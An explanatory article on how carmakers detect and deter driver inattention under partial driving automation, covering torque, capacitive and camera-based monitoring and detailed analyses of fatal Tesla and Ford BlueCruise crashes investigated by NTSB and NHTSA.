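# Detecting and deterring misuse of partial driving automation, and what it suggests for AI agents

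## What partial automation asks of a driver, and how drivers misuse it

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches while a human driver watches the traffic and stands ready to take over. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise, and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, classifies the technology as a convenience feature. It finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and warns that it can add dangers because drivers who use it lose concentration more easily.

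Partial automation depends on drivers to keep watching the road, and they do not always do so. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reported that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading source of safety problems. The Italian brake maker Brembo funded the survey, which measured professional opinion rather than crashes. Carmakers have responded to misuse with steering-wheel sensors, driver-facing cameras, warnings, temporary lockouts and limits on where the automation will run. Developers of AI agents, systems that send messages, buy things or change files for a user, now face a similar problem because they also often rely on a person to check what the agent is about to do.

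### The division of labour at Level 2

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. SAE is an engineering standards body, and US regulators have adopted its terms. Partial automation is Level 2: the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver must supervise constantly, notice hazards the system misses and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the person need not supervise but must drive when the feature requests it. At Level 4, according to a summary chart from SAE (2021), the feature never requires the person to take over, but it runs only under limited conditions.

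An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. SAE also defines each level by the role it expects the driver to play, regardless of what the driver actually does. With partial automation, a driver who stops watching the road is still responsible for watching it. The definitions don't cover how to get drivers to do so.

The driver must also judge when to switch the automation on or off. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels of driving automation, calls this a "fatal flaw", arguing that many of the system's tasks are hidden and depend on one another, so the driver is unlikely to know when to switch it off.

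Ford's cruise control supports the objection. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examines two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, and together they killed three people. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph limit, so a driver could read the whole manual and still not know that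 a stopped car on a fast road was the hazard to watch for.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the driver's role as changing from system operator to system supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew on process plants and aircraft flight decks to argue that supervising can be harder than operating. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including catching the machine's failures.

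Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which showed that when very little happens on a source of information, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. She also distrusted the usual method of forcing operators to pay attention, making them keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

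The driver must also be ready to take over, and automation erodes the ability to do so. Manual skills fade without use, and the operator loses the up-to-date understanding of the situation needed for good decisions. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before a shift to build up that understanding, but a driver who looks up from a phone has only a second or two. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car covers about 110 feet every second. Level 2 automation relies on the driver to handle some of its fastest failures. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought engineers should not build the process if they could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

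According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of how researchers measure vigilance in partially automated cars, most of these systems work on highways, where the scenery is limited and drivers seldom need to respond to anything. The automation then takes over much of the little that drivers still had to do.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect in two experiments with a total of 40 people. Participants worked at a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, handling a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at a high or low level, in some conditions and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people working with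 the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those working with the variable one. Researchers call this decline automation complacency, in which a person monitors a machine less as its behaviour becomes familiar.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do. Level 2 drivers are only supposed to supervise, but they may still become complacent, partly because they take up other tasks, usually on a screen. Serious errors may also be much rarer on the road. The simulator malfunctioned often enough for the researchers to vary reliability in ten-minute blocks, whereas a lane-centering system may run for hours without a serious error, which is much closer to the sparse signal in Bainbridge's vigilance studies.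 Variable reliability kept people alert in the experiment, but it doesn't offer carmakers an easy remedy. Bainbridge had already rejected raising a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it, and doing so on a public road would be unacceptable anyway.

Fatigue makes matters worse. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared an autonomous drive with a manual one in people who had kept to their normal sleep schedules. With the autonomous drive, participants felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention. Driving by hand had apparently masked their ordinary tiredness.

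### Four failures that need different remedies

People use "misuse" for several things that have little in common except the outcome.

Boredom and sleepiness can make a driver's attention drift without the driver choosing it. The threat of a penalty does little to prevent this, because the driver has made no decision that a penalty could change. A quick alert, a rest, or a design that keeps the driver physically involved does help. Drowsiness is also hard to detect. The Mach-E's camera detects distraction but not drowsiness. Ford has a separate feature for drowsiness, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only while the driver steers by hand. It is therefore unavailable when the driver isn't steering, which is when the sleepiness study found that drivers became sleepiest.

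Unlike drift, some non-driving activity is deliberate. The driver picks up a phone or reads because the car seems to be driving well enough without help. NTSB cites research in which drivers disengaged in situations they regarded as less risky. Because the driver is making a choice, a system can discourage it somewhat by becoming annoying, slowing the car or locking the driver out for a while. Deliberate activity can be hard to distinguish from drift, though. The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station and kept glancing at the central screen. Each glance was deliberate, but he probably did not intend to stop supervising the car.

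Drivers also use the automation in conditions that do not suit it, and even a fully attentive driver can do this. A camera that tracks the eyes cannot prevent such misuse, so the software has to limit use by road, speed or weather. In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise permitted this because a reduced speed limit did not by itself restrict hands-free operation, and the driver could run BlueCruise without the feature that ties cruising speed to the posted limit. The driver had also been drinking, which the camera's software did not check for.

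The last failure is confusion about what the car is doing. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) defines mode confusion as uncertainty about whether the car is under manual or automated control, or about which automated mode is active. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads. It changes between them during a trip, for example switching to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. Ford's data from the San Antonio trip cover about ten minutes, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time the car moved repeatedly between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise, and twice displayed an instruction to put hands on the wheel. The driver complied within two seconds both times, so nothing suggests he was confused, but the data show how often a driver may have to keep track of which mode is active.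 Carmakers can address this problem with clearer displays and fewer modes, but not by punishing the driver.

A single incident can involve more than one of these failures. In August 2026, San Francisco 49ers coach Kyle Shanahan described a crash in his Tesla (*Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident*, NBC Sports, 2026). He had used Autopilot for nine years and said he was "pretty comfortable with it". When his phone fell into the back of the car, he turned round to get it. He does not know whether the system then malfunctioned or he "knocked it off" as he turned. This is his own account, and the cause remains open. If he did switch it off by accident, his deliberate inattention led directly to a mode error that he was in no position to notice.

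### From signal to reaction

Safeguards against all four failures follow the same sequence. A sensor picks up a signal, software infers a state from it and selects a response, and the operator reacts.

On the Mach-E, the signal comes from a camera on the steering column that records where the driver is looking and the position of the head. The software assigns the gaze to one of several zones, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only the windshield as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the software infers that the driver is distracted. It then shows a visual warning, in most cases with a chime, to get the driver to look back at the road. If the driver still does not look up, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes the car. A geographic limit has the same structure. The signal is the car's satellite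 position, the inferred state is that the car is on an approved highway, and the response is permission to drive hands-free.

Driver monitoring can fail at any step. The NTSB found that Ford's system did not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of the road. The camera correctly measured where the driver's eyes were pointed, but the software wrongly classified the driver as watching the road.

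That is a missed detection, in which the driver is not paying attention but the system detects no problem. The San Antonio crash is a clearer example. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and spent much longer looking at the central screen. The software recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its five-second timer. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the system warns or intervenes when nothing is wrong. Over time, people learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, or they switch it off.

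Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a camera registers 1,000 occasions when a driver's eyes seem to leave the road for a while. The driver is distracted in 100 of them. In the other 900, the driver is following the traffic, perhaps checking a blind spot, or looking straight ahead through sunglasses that the camera misreads. The distracted episodes mostly last longer, but the durations overlap. The designer has to choose how many seconds to wait before alerting the driver.

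| Alert after | Distracted episodes caught | Missed detections | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 60 | 40 | 18 | 77% |
| 3 seconds | 90 | 10 | 180 | 33% |

The shorter limit cuts missed detections from 40 to 10 but multiplies false alarms by ten. Two in three alerts are now wrong, largely because attentive episodes outnumber distracted ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. Changing the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a signal on which attentive and distracted episodes overlap less.

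Designers can also set different thresholds for different responses. A needless chime does little harm, while needless emergency braking at highway speed can cause a crash, so it makes sense to require more certainty for braking than for a warning. Ford's collision-avoidance system worked this way in the Philadelphia crash. Its combined radar and camera sensing detected the stationary car ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. The detection met the lower threshold for a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

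## Inferring attention from hands on the steering wheel

The cheapest way to check on a Level 2 driver is to measure steering torque, the twisting force the driver's hands apply to the wheel. Power steering already needs a sensor for this force, so a carmaker mostly has to add software. In the late 2010s, according to the NTSB, six carmakers relied on torque as their only evidence that the driver was engaged. But torque can at best show that someone is holding the wheel, and that person may still be looking at a phone.

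### From force to "hands on"

The sensor uses a torsion bar, a metal rod in the steering column. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) describes the arrangement in a 2013 electric Ford Focus, where the sensor sits at the base of the column. When the driver turns the wheel, the front tyres resist and the bar twists slightly. The sensor converts the twist into a torque reading, which the power-steering computer uses to set how much its motor helps, with less help at higher speeds.

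The same reading can reveal a hand on the wheel while the automation is steering. If nobody is holding the wheel, it turns with the column and the bar barely twists, but a hand that resists the movement twists the bar more.

Software then has to convert a fluctuating torque reading into a yes or no on whether the driver is holding the wheel. A simple version sets a minimum torque and restarts a timer whenever the reading passes it. If the timer reaches its limit, the car warns the driver. "Hands on" therefore means that the driver applied enough torque at some point in the last few seconds or minutes, and the driver may have let go since. On one 2017 Tesla, using the turn signal or the cruise-control lever also restarted the timer.

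If the driver applies too much force to the wheel, the system treats it as a takeover and switches itself off. The driver therefore has to push hard enough to be detected but not hard enough to override the system. Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said this was difficult. One said that nudging the wheel slightly too hard in a curve leaves the driver halfway round the bend without Autopilot. Another sometimes hovered a hand over the wheel to avoid switching the system off by accident. A torque sensor would not detect that hand, even though the driver was ready to use it.

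Torque sensing produces both false alarms and missed detections. False alarms happen when a driver grips the wheel lightly. An attentive driver on a straight road may exert almost no force, and Hollmer and Fischer (2023), in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, note that torque-based systems often tell such drivers to put their hands on the wheel when their hands are already there. Tesla told investigators that the weight of the hands is often enough to register but that a light touch sometimes is not.

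A steering-wheel sensor can miss inattention when the driver rests a hand on the wheel. Drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said they placed their hands on the wheel mainly so the sensor would detect them, not to steer. One kept a single hand there with just enough weight to register. The sensor would warn an attentive driver whose hands were off the wheel, but not a driver who rested a hand on it while checking email. Another interviewee said he would rather share the road with the attentive driver.

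### Detecting touch without force

Capacitive sensing deals with the light grip. The carmaker wraps a conductive mat around the core of the steering wheel and makes it part of an electrical circuit that oscillates at a natural frequency. A hand close to the mat increases its capacitance, its ability to store charge, and this lowers the frequency. Hollmer and Fischer give the relationship for an ideal circuit as

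f = 1 / (2π √(L (Cₖ + Cₛ)))

where L is the inductance of the coil, Cₖ the capacitance of a fixed capacitor and Cₛ that of the mat. Because the frequency depends on a square root, the signal is small: a 2% rise in total capacitance lowers the frequency by only about 1%. But the driver does not have to push or pull on anything to produce it.

The harder part is deciding how large a change in the capacitive reading counts as a touch, because the size depends on the driver's body and the surroundings. One published method adjusts its threshold to each driver's recent touches. Hollmer and Fischer point out that if someone usually touches the wheel very lightly, the threshold falls until two hands near the wheel, but not on it, could count as a touch. A Volkswagen patent describes using the torque sensor to identify moments when the driver is certainly holding the wheel, then calibrating the capacitive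 readings against them.

Hollmer and Fischer instead trained a small neural network on how quickly the capacitance changes, using 200 milliseconds of readings at a time. It classified about 99% of the recorded samples correctly. They then ran it on a microcontroller and touched a real steering wheel at set points. The system detected every grip with one or two hands. It never detected two fingers on the inner rim, where a seam increases the distance to the mat, and it had trouble where the spokes meet the rim. It took 108 to 294 milliseconds to detect a two-finger touch and 30 to 60 milliseconds to detect its release. An earlier torque-based system that they cite took a few seconds to detect that the driver had let go.

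Capacitive sensing is faster and causes fewer false alarms for drivers with a light grip. But it doesn't catch a driver who reads email with one hand resting on the wheel, because it only detects touch.

### Two fatal crashes with different records of contact

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot struck a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, and the car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructed his contact with the steering wheel from the car's data. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected torque on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1.1% of the time.

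The car displayed a message seven times telling the driver to hold the wheel and followed it with a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. These counts suggest that the driver waited for a warning, touched the wheel for three or four seconds and let go again, which was enough to keep Autopilot running. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without torque on the wheel, depending partly on whether the car was following another vehicle. At lower speeds, the car gave no warning unless it was cornering fairly hard. The longest stretch between alerts without detected hands lasted nearly six minutes.

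The driver's last recorded input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, raised the cruising speed to 74 mph. Fortune (2017) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds before the crash. He neither braked nor steered, and NTSB could not establish what had distracted him. Autopilot did not react either, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise traffic crossing the car's path.

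The driver in the second crash touched the wheel much more. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling on Autopilot along a highway in Mountain View, California, when it steered left out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. It then accelerated and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion that was supposed to protect vehicles there.

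According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car detected torque on the steering wheel for 65.6% of the time that Autopilot was active and for 57% of the last minute before the crash. The driver's hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds during the final 15 minutes, but he received no warning because the system waited three minutes in those conditions. The car detected no torque in the last six seconds, as it left its lane and headed for the barrier, though his hands may still have been resting lightly on the wheel.

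His phone logs show that a strategy game was in the foreground when the crash happened, and the phone's data use over the previous 11.5 minutes was consistent with online play. The logs cannot show whether he was holding the phone, so NTSB described the game as the likely source of his distraction. It also found that he had probably played during his commute on each of the previous four days.

A shorter time limit might have changed the outcome in Williston. UN rules for lane-keeping systems, which apply in Europe, require a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. The driver gave no recorded input for almost two minutes before the crash, so a 15-second limit would probably have triggered a warning, although he might have responded with another brief touch.

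The same limit would not have helped in Mountain View, where the final stretch without torque lasted about six seconds. With a 15-second allowance, a car at 70 mph travels about 1,540 feet, more than a quarter of a mile, before the first warning. In the three minutes that Tesla allowed in 2018, it would travel three and a half miles. By 2020 Tesla had cut the delay to ten seconds at 90 mph, but a car at that speed still travels a quarter of a mile in that time. NHTSA had found that most crash situations leave the driver less than three seconds to notice the hazard and react. A timer short enough to catch lapses of that length would constantly warn attentive drivers who hold the wheel lightly.

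### Hands on the wheel at emergency scenes

Neither crash isolates the problem of a driver who rests a hand on the wheel without paying attention, because both cars had detected no torque in the final seconds. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) provides better evidence. It examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended the system for.

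In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. That is more than twice the time available in most crash situations, and long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 820 feet. In all 11 crashes with detailed vehicle data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel in the lead-up to the impact, but none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before it.

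Few of the drivers had received a warning about their own engagement, although NHTSA's counts are not quite consistent. NHTSA says in one passage that nine of the 11 cars gave no such alert until the last minute before the collision, and that four of those nine gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. In another, it says that only two drivers received an alert within five minutes of the crash. On either count, most of the drivers had met the monitoring system's requirements until at least the final minute. Many of the cars also gave a separate collision warning, but only immediately before impact.

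NHTSA also reviewed a broader set of Autopilot crashes. In 37 of the 43 with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence of inattention, since a driver who looks up in alarm may grab the wheel just before the crash. The 11 emergency-scene crashes are stronger evidence because those drivers had several seconds to act.

All of these figures come from crashes. They exclude drivers who were holding the wheel, saw the fire truck and steered around it, so they cannot show how much hand contact reduces the risk. They do show that a driver can comply with a hands-on rule and still fail to respond to a large, visible hazard. NHTSA, which published a larger crash analysis in 2024, concluded from the small number of alerts that drivers may have been complying with the system as Tesla designed it. It added that driver misuse does not rule out a defect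 in the car, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

### The case for torque sensing, and recommendation H-17-42

Torque sensing still has advantages. It costs little, and it works in the dark and when the driver wears sunglasses. It is also more private than a camera because it records no image of the driver's face or passengers.

Hand contact also shows that the driver is in a position to steer, whereas a driver who is watching the road may have both hands in his lap and need to reach for the wheel first. The Mountain View driver had told family and a friend that Autopilot kept steering towards the same barrier. In the car's data, NTSB found two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, when the car appeared to make the same leftward movement in the same area. Both times the car had detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. Investigators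 had to infer the location from his usual route, and two incidents prove little, but they fit the idea that a driver already holding the wheel can correct a steering error quickly.

In its report on the Williston crash, the NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road, the traffic or the automation's behaviour. Its recommendation H-17-42 asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to find more effective ways to sense how engaged the driver is and to alert drivers who are not engaged enough. The recommendation did not specify cameras.

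Williston alone was weak support for that conclusion, because the sensor had correctly indicated for almost the whole trip that the driver was not holding the wheel, and the software had allowed it. A much shorter timer was as obvious a remedy as a different sensor. The argument about vision was still sound, since it depends on what torque can measure and not on what happened in one crash. The emergency-scene data later provided the missing cases, in which the sensor registered hands on the wheel and the driver still did not react. Some drivers also tamper with the sensor so that it registers hands that are not there.

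The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, and carmakers responded at different speeds. According to Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves*, by spring 2018 General Motors was using an infrared camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and Subaru had announced one for its 2019 Forester. Neither was among the six companies that received the NTSB's recommendations. Tesla still relied on the wheel sensor. The Model 3 had a camera inside, but Tesla had not said whether it could monitor drivers.

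Consumer Reports noted that by early 2020, five of the six companies had replied to the NTSB, explaining their technology and their efforts to reduce misuse. Tesla had not officially replied, though it had given investigators details of its shorter warning times. Shorter warning times did not change what the sensor measured, so the NTSB classified Tesla's response as unacceptable and asked for national performance standards for driver monitoring.

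The recommendation was still open in March 2026, when NTSB rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable in its report on the two Ford crashes. It did not name the carmaker with the unacceptable response, but Tesla was the only recipient with that rating in 2020. NTSB also judged that torque sensing combined with a driver-facing camera is better than torque sensing alone. Ford's cars have both, but they check for torque only in the hands-required mode, so in both crashes the car relied on the camera alone.

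## Tracking the driver's eyes

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes gives better evidence of attention than a torque sensor, but it can still be wrong. In both Ford crashes the NTSB investigated, the software rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The San Antonio driver was mostly looking at the central screen, and the Philadelphia driver was probably looking at a phone.

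### From an infrared image to a gaze zone

Driver-facing cameras generally use near-infrared light. People cannot see it, so small lamps can light the driver's face at night without dazzling anyone. In each image, software finds the face and landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and works out from their positions which way the head is pointing. It then finds the pupils and estimates how far the eyes have turned within the head. For a sideways look, the two angles roughly add up:

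gaze angle = head angle + angle of the eyes within the head

A driver who turns her head 10° to the right and her eyes another 20° is looking about 30° to the right.

The software needs to measure the angles of both the head and the eyes because people look away in different ways. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, distinguishes two kinds of movement in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). In an "owl" movement, the head turns and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, the eyes shift while the face stays pointed forward. A system that measures only the head would miss a driver who reads a screen with a lizard movement.

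Sunglasses can hide the driver's eyes if the lenses block too much of the camera's own light, regardless of how dark they look to a person. To earn points from Euro NCAP, a system has to work through lenses that transmit more than 70% of that light. If lenses that transmit less than 15% stop it working, it has to tell the driver within ten seconds. It must also work for every skin tone, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, and in light levels from near darkness to full daylight.

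A hand at the top of the steering wheel can block a camera mounted behind the wheel. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has the test driver grip the upper part of the wheel for at least ten seconds to check that the car reports the blocked view. Cars with the camera at the rear-view mirror or on the pillar beside the windshield can normally skip this test.

Even when the camera has a clear view of the driver's eyes, the Mach-E's estimate of gaze angle can be off by as much as 4.1°. That is an error of about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windshield, 36 inches from the driver's eyes, and about 21 feet, or nearly two lanes, at 300 feet down the road. The system can therefore distinguish a glance at the windshield from one at the central screen, but it can't determine whether the driver has looked at a particular car ahead. This is why the software sorts gaze into a few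 large zones.

### When the timer starts again

A timer uses the zone readings to determine whether the driver has looked away for too long. Ford's five-second count normally restarts when the driver looks forward for 0.2 seconds, which corresponds to one stored reading because the Mach-E stores five a second. Ford told the NTSB that the driver needs to look forward for longer after an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, but that such cases are unusual.

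Euro NCAP uses two limits. A "long distraction" is a single look away that reaches a limit the carmaker sets between three and four seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 205 feet in the two seconds between a three-second limit and Ford's five-second limit. A "short distraction" is a series of glances away that add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. This limit is meant for drivers who keep looking up, but too briefly to take in the traffic.

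The cumulative limit depends heavily on how long the driver must look back at the road to reset the count. The NTSB describes Euro NCAP's rule as requiring two seconds of forward gaze. The current protocol requires only that the driver look ahead long enough to fully interpret the situation, and Euro NCAP's tests use whatever reset time the carmaker declares. Carmakers can also earn the points by detecting repeated glances in a different way, so two cars could both satisfy Euro NCAP and respond differently to the same driver.

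Some looks away from the road are part of driving, so a low limit can produce many needless warnings. When a driver looks at a mirror or the instruments for too long, Euro NCAP gives points if the car makes its crash-avoidance systems more sensitive, and does not require a warning. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), the previous edition, specifies that collision warning or emergency braking should trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver, starting within one second of the eyes leaving the road. At 70 mph, that gains about 20 feet. Euro NCAP counts looking at the central screen as unrelated to driving, although drivers also use the screen to navigate.

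Euro NCAP's test drivers also note needless alerts while driving on public roads. Euro NCAP can withhold points for a feature that drivers would find seriously objectionable, which gives carmakers some reason not to meet the limits by warning everybody constantly.

### The last seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, ahead of the San Antonio driver's Ford. The NTSB could not establish why it had stopped, although its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford driver did not brake or steer. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

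His car had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Both warnings combined a message with a chime, so he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds each time. It may have been eight seconds if he was looking at the instrument panel, because the car then shows only a message at first and chimes three seconds later. Ford's data do not distinguish the two cases.

When the second warning came, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in plain view. The driver evidently looked up, because the warnings had stopped by the time the detailed recording began, five seconds before impact. That recording shows him repeatedly looking back at the central screen.

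| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length | Continuous time off the road | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | restarts | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | restarts | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | restarts | 4.0 s |

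One passage in the NTSB report gives the total length of the three forward glances as 0.4 seconds. But the report's list of individual glances adds up to one second, and the longest glance lasted 0.4 seconds.

As recorded, none of these glances was long enough to trigger a warning under either continuous limit. The longest lasted 1.6 seconds, while Ford's limit is five seconds and Euro NCAP's is three. All were also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car screen. The first glance may have started before the recording did. It cannot have lasted five seconds, because the driver had looked up after the warning at eight seconds, but it could have lasted more than three if he looked up only for an instant.

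The driver probably reached Euro NCAP's cumulative limit of ten seconds, but this is less clear-cut. The NTSB added the four recorded seconds to the two long glances that triggered the warnings, and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the warning at 29 seconds came at the end of a long glance, most of which happened more than 30 seconds before impact. Counting only the part inside the window gives roughly 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time he took to respond to the warnings and any shorter glances that the car did not record.

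Whether a warning would have followed depends on the resets. The car did not keep a continuous record of his gaze before the last five seconds, so nobody knows whether he ever looked ahead for two seconds at a stretch. The three seconds after the second warning matter most:

- If he spent two of those three seconds looking at the road, the count restarted. It then reached at most about five seconds by the time of the crash, and he got no warning.
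- If he only glanced up, and the second warning had followed an eight-second look away, the total reached ten seconds no later than 2.6 seconds before impact.
- If he only glanced up after a five-second look away, the total came to nine seconds at impact. It reached ten only if he looked away for another second during the gap, or if earlier glances still counted.

A warning 2.6 seconds before impact would have come about 285 feet from the Honda. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. With that response time, the San Antonio driver would have had a little over half a second left to brake or swerve. He might have reduced the impact, but he could not have stopped.

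The warning at eight seconds came early enough to prevent the crash, but the driver still did not register what was ahead. A rule that kept the warning going until he had watched the road for two full seconds might have helped him more than a lower limit. Another approach would avoid resets altogether. A background review for the European Commission lists a threshold from earlier research of more than two seconds spent looking away from the road within any six-second period. The San Antonio driver exceeded it even counting only the glances in the table, but an attentive driver who checks the mirrors and speedometer before changing lanes could exceed it too.

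### A phone in the line of sight

The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. A Hyundai had stopped in the left lane behind a disabled Toyota, apparently to help, and the Ford hit it at 72 mph. Both other drivers died. The Ford driver had received one warning for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash, and her eyes were back on the road three seconds after the warning. For the last five seconds, the software classified her gaze as continuously on the windshield and rated her as attentive with high confidence.

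The camera also saved one still image, taken two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with both eyes open and her forearms resting on the steering wheel. Her left hand is holding a dark, rectangular object, but only the bottom of it is in the frame. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment, but the NTSB could not examine the phone itself, so it described phone use only as likely.

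To test whether the system would miss a phone in that position, investigators recreated the scene in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in November 2024. They adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's view matched the saved image. A volunteer then looked at a series of markers, and at a phone he held at the top of the wheel, while investigators read off the zone the software assigned to each look.

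| What the volunteer looked at | Zone the software assigned |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Marker on the lower windshield | Windshield |
| Marker just below the windshield | Instruments (in one case alternating with windshield) |
| Phone held upright | Windshield |
| Phone held sideways | Windshield |

The software therefore classified nearly all the markers correctly and the phone wrongly every time. Gaze angle gives direction but not distance, so a phone that sticks up above the steering wheel produces the same reading as the road behind it. Measuring gaze angle more accurately would not help. The test involved one person in one stationary car. It shows that the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone in that position without triggering a warning, but it cannot prove what she was looking at.

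The remedy is to detect the phone as well as track the eyes. The camera on the steering column could not see the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield, although one mounted higher might. The IIHS tests whether a car detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized object. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting a phone held on the upper left or upper right of the steering wheel, or held up against the windshield to one side. But it leaves out the central area of the driver's view, so a car with full marks could still fail to detect a phone held straight ahead.

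### Seeing a hazard without responding to it

Even if a camera could tell exactly what a driver was looking at, the driver might still not act. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track with 106 drivers in three experiments. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way.

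Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them that the system had limits and needed supervision. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers' expectations were to blame. After half an hour of faultless automation, drivers could see the obstacle and not realise that they had to avoid it themselves. People may trust an experimenter's car on a closed track more than their own car in traffic, so 28% is not an estimate of the crash rate on public roads. But poor monitoring does not explain the crashes, since these drivers would have passed both a torque check and a gaze check.

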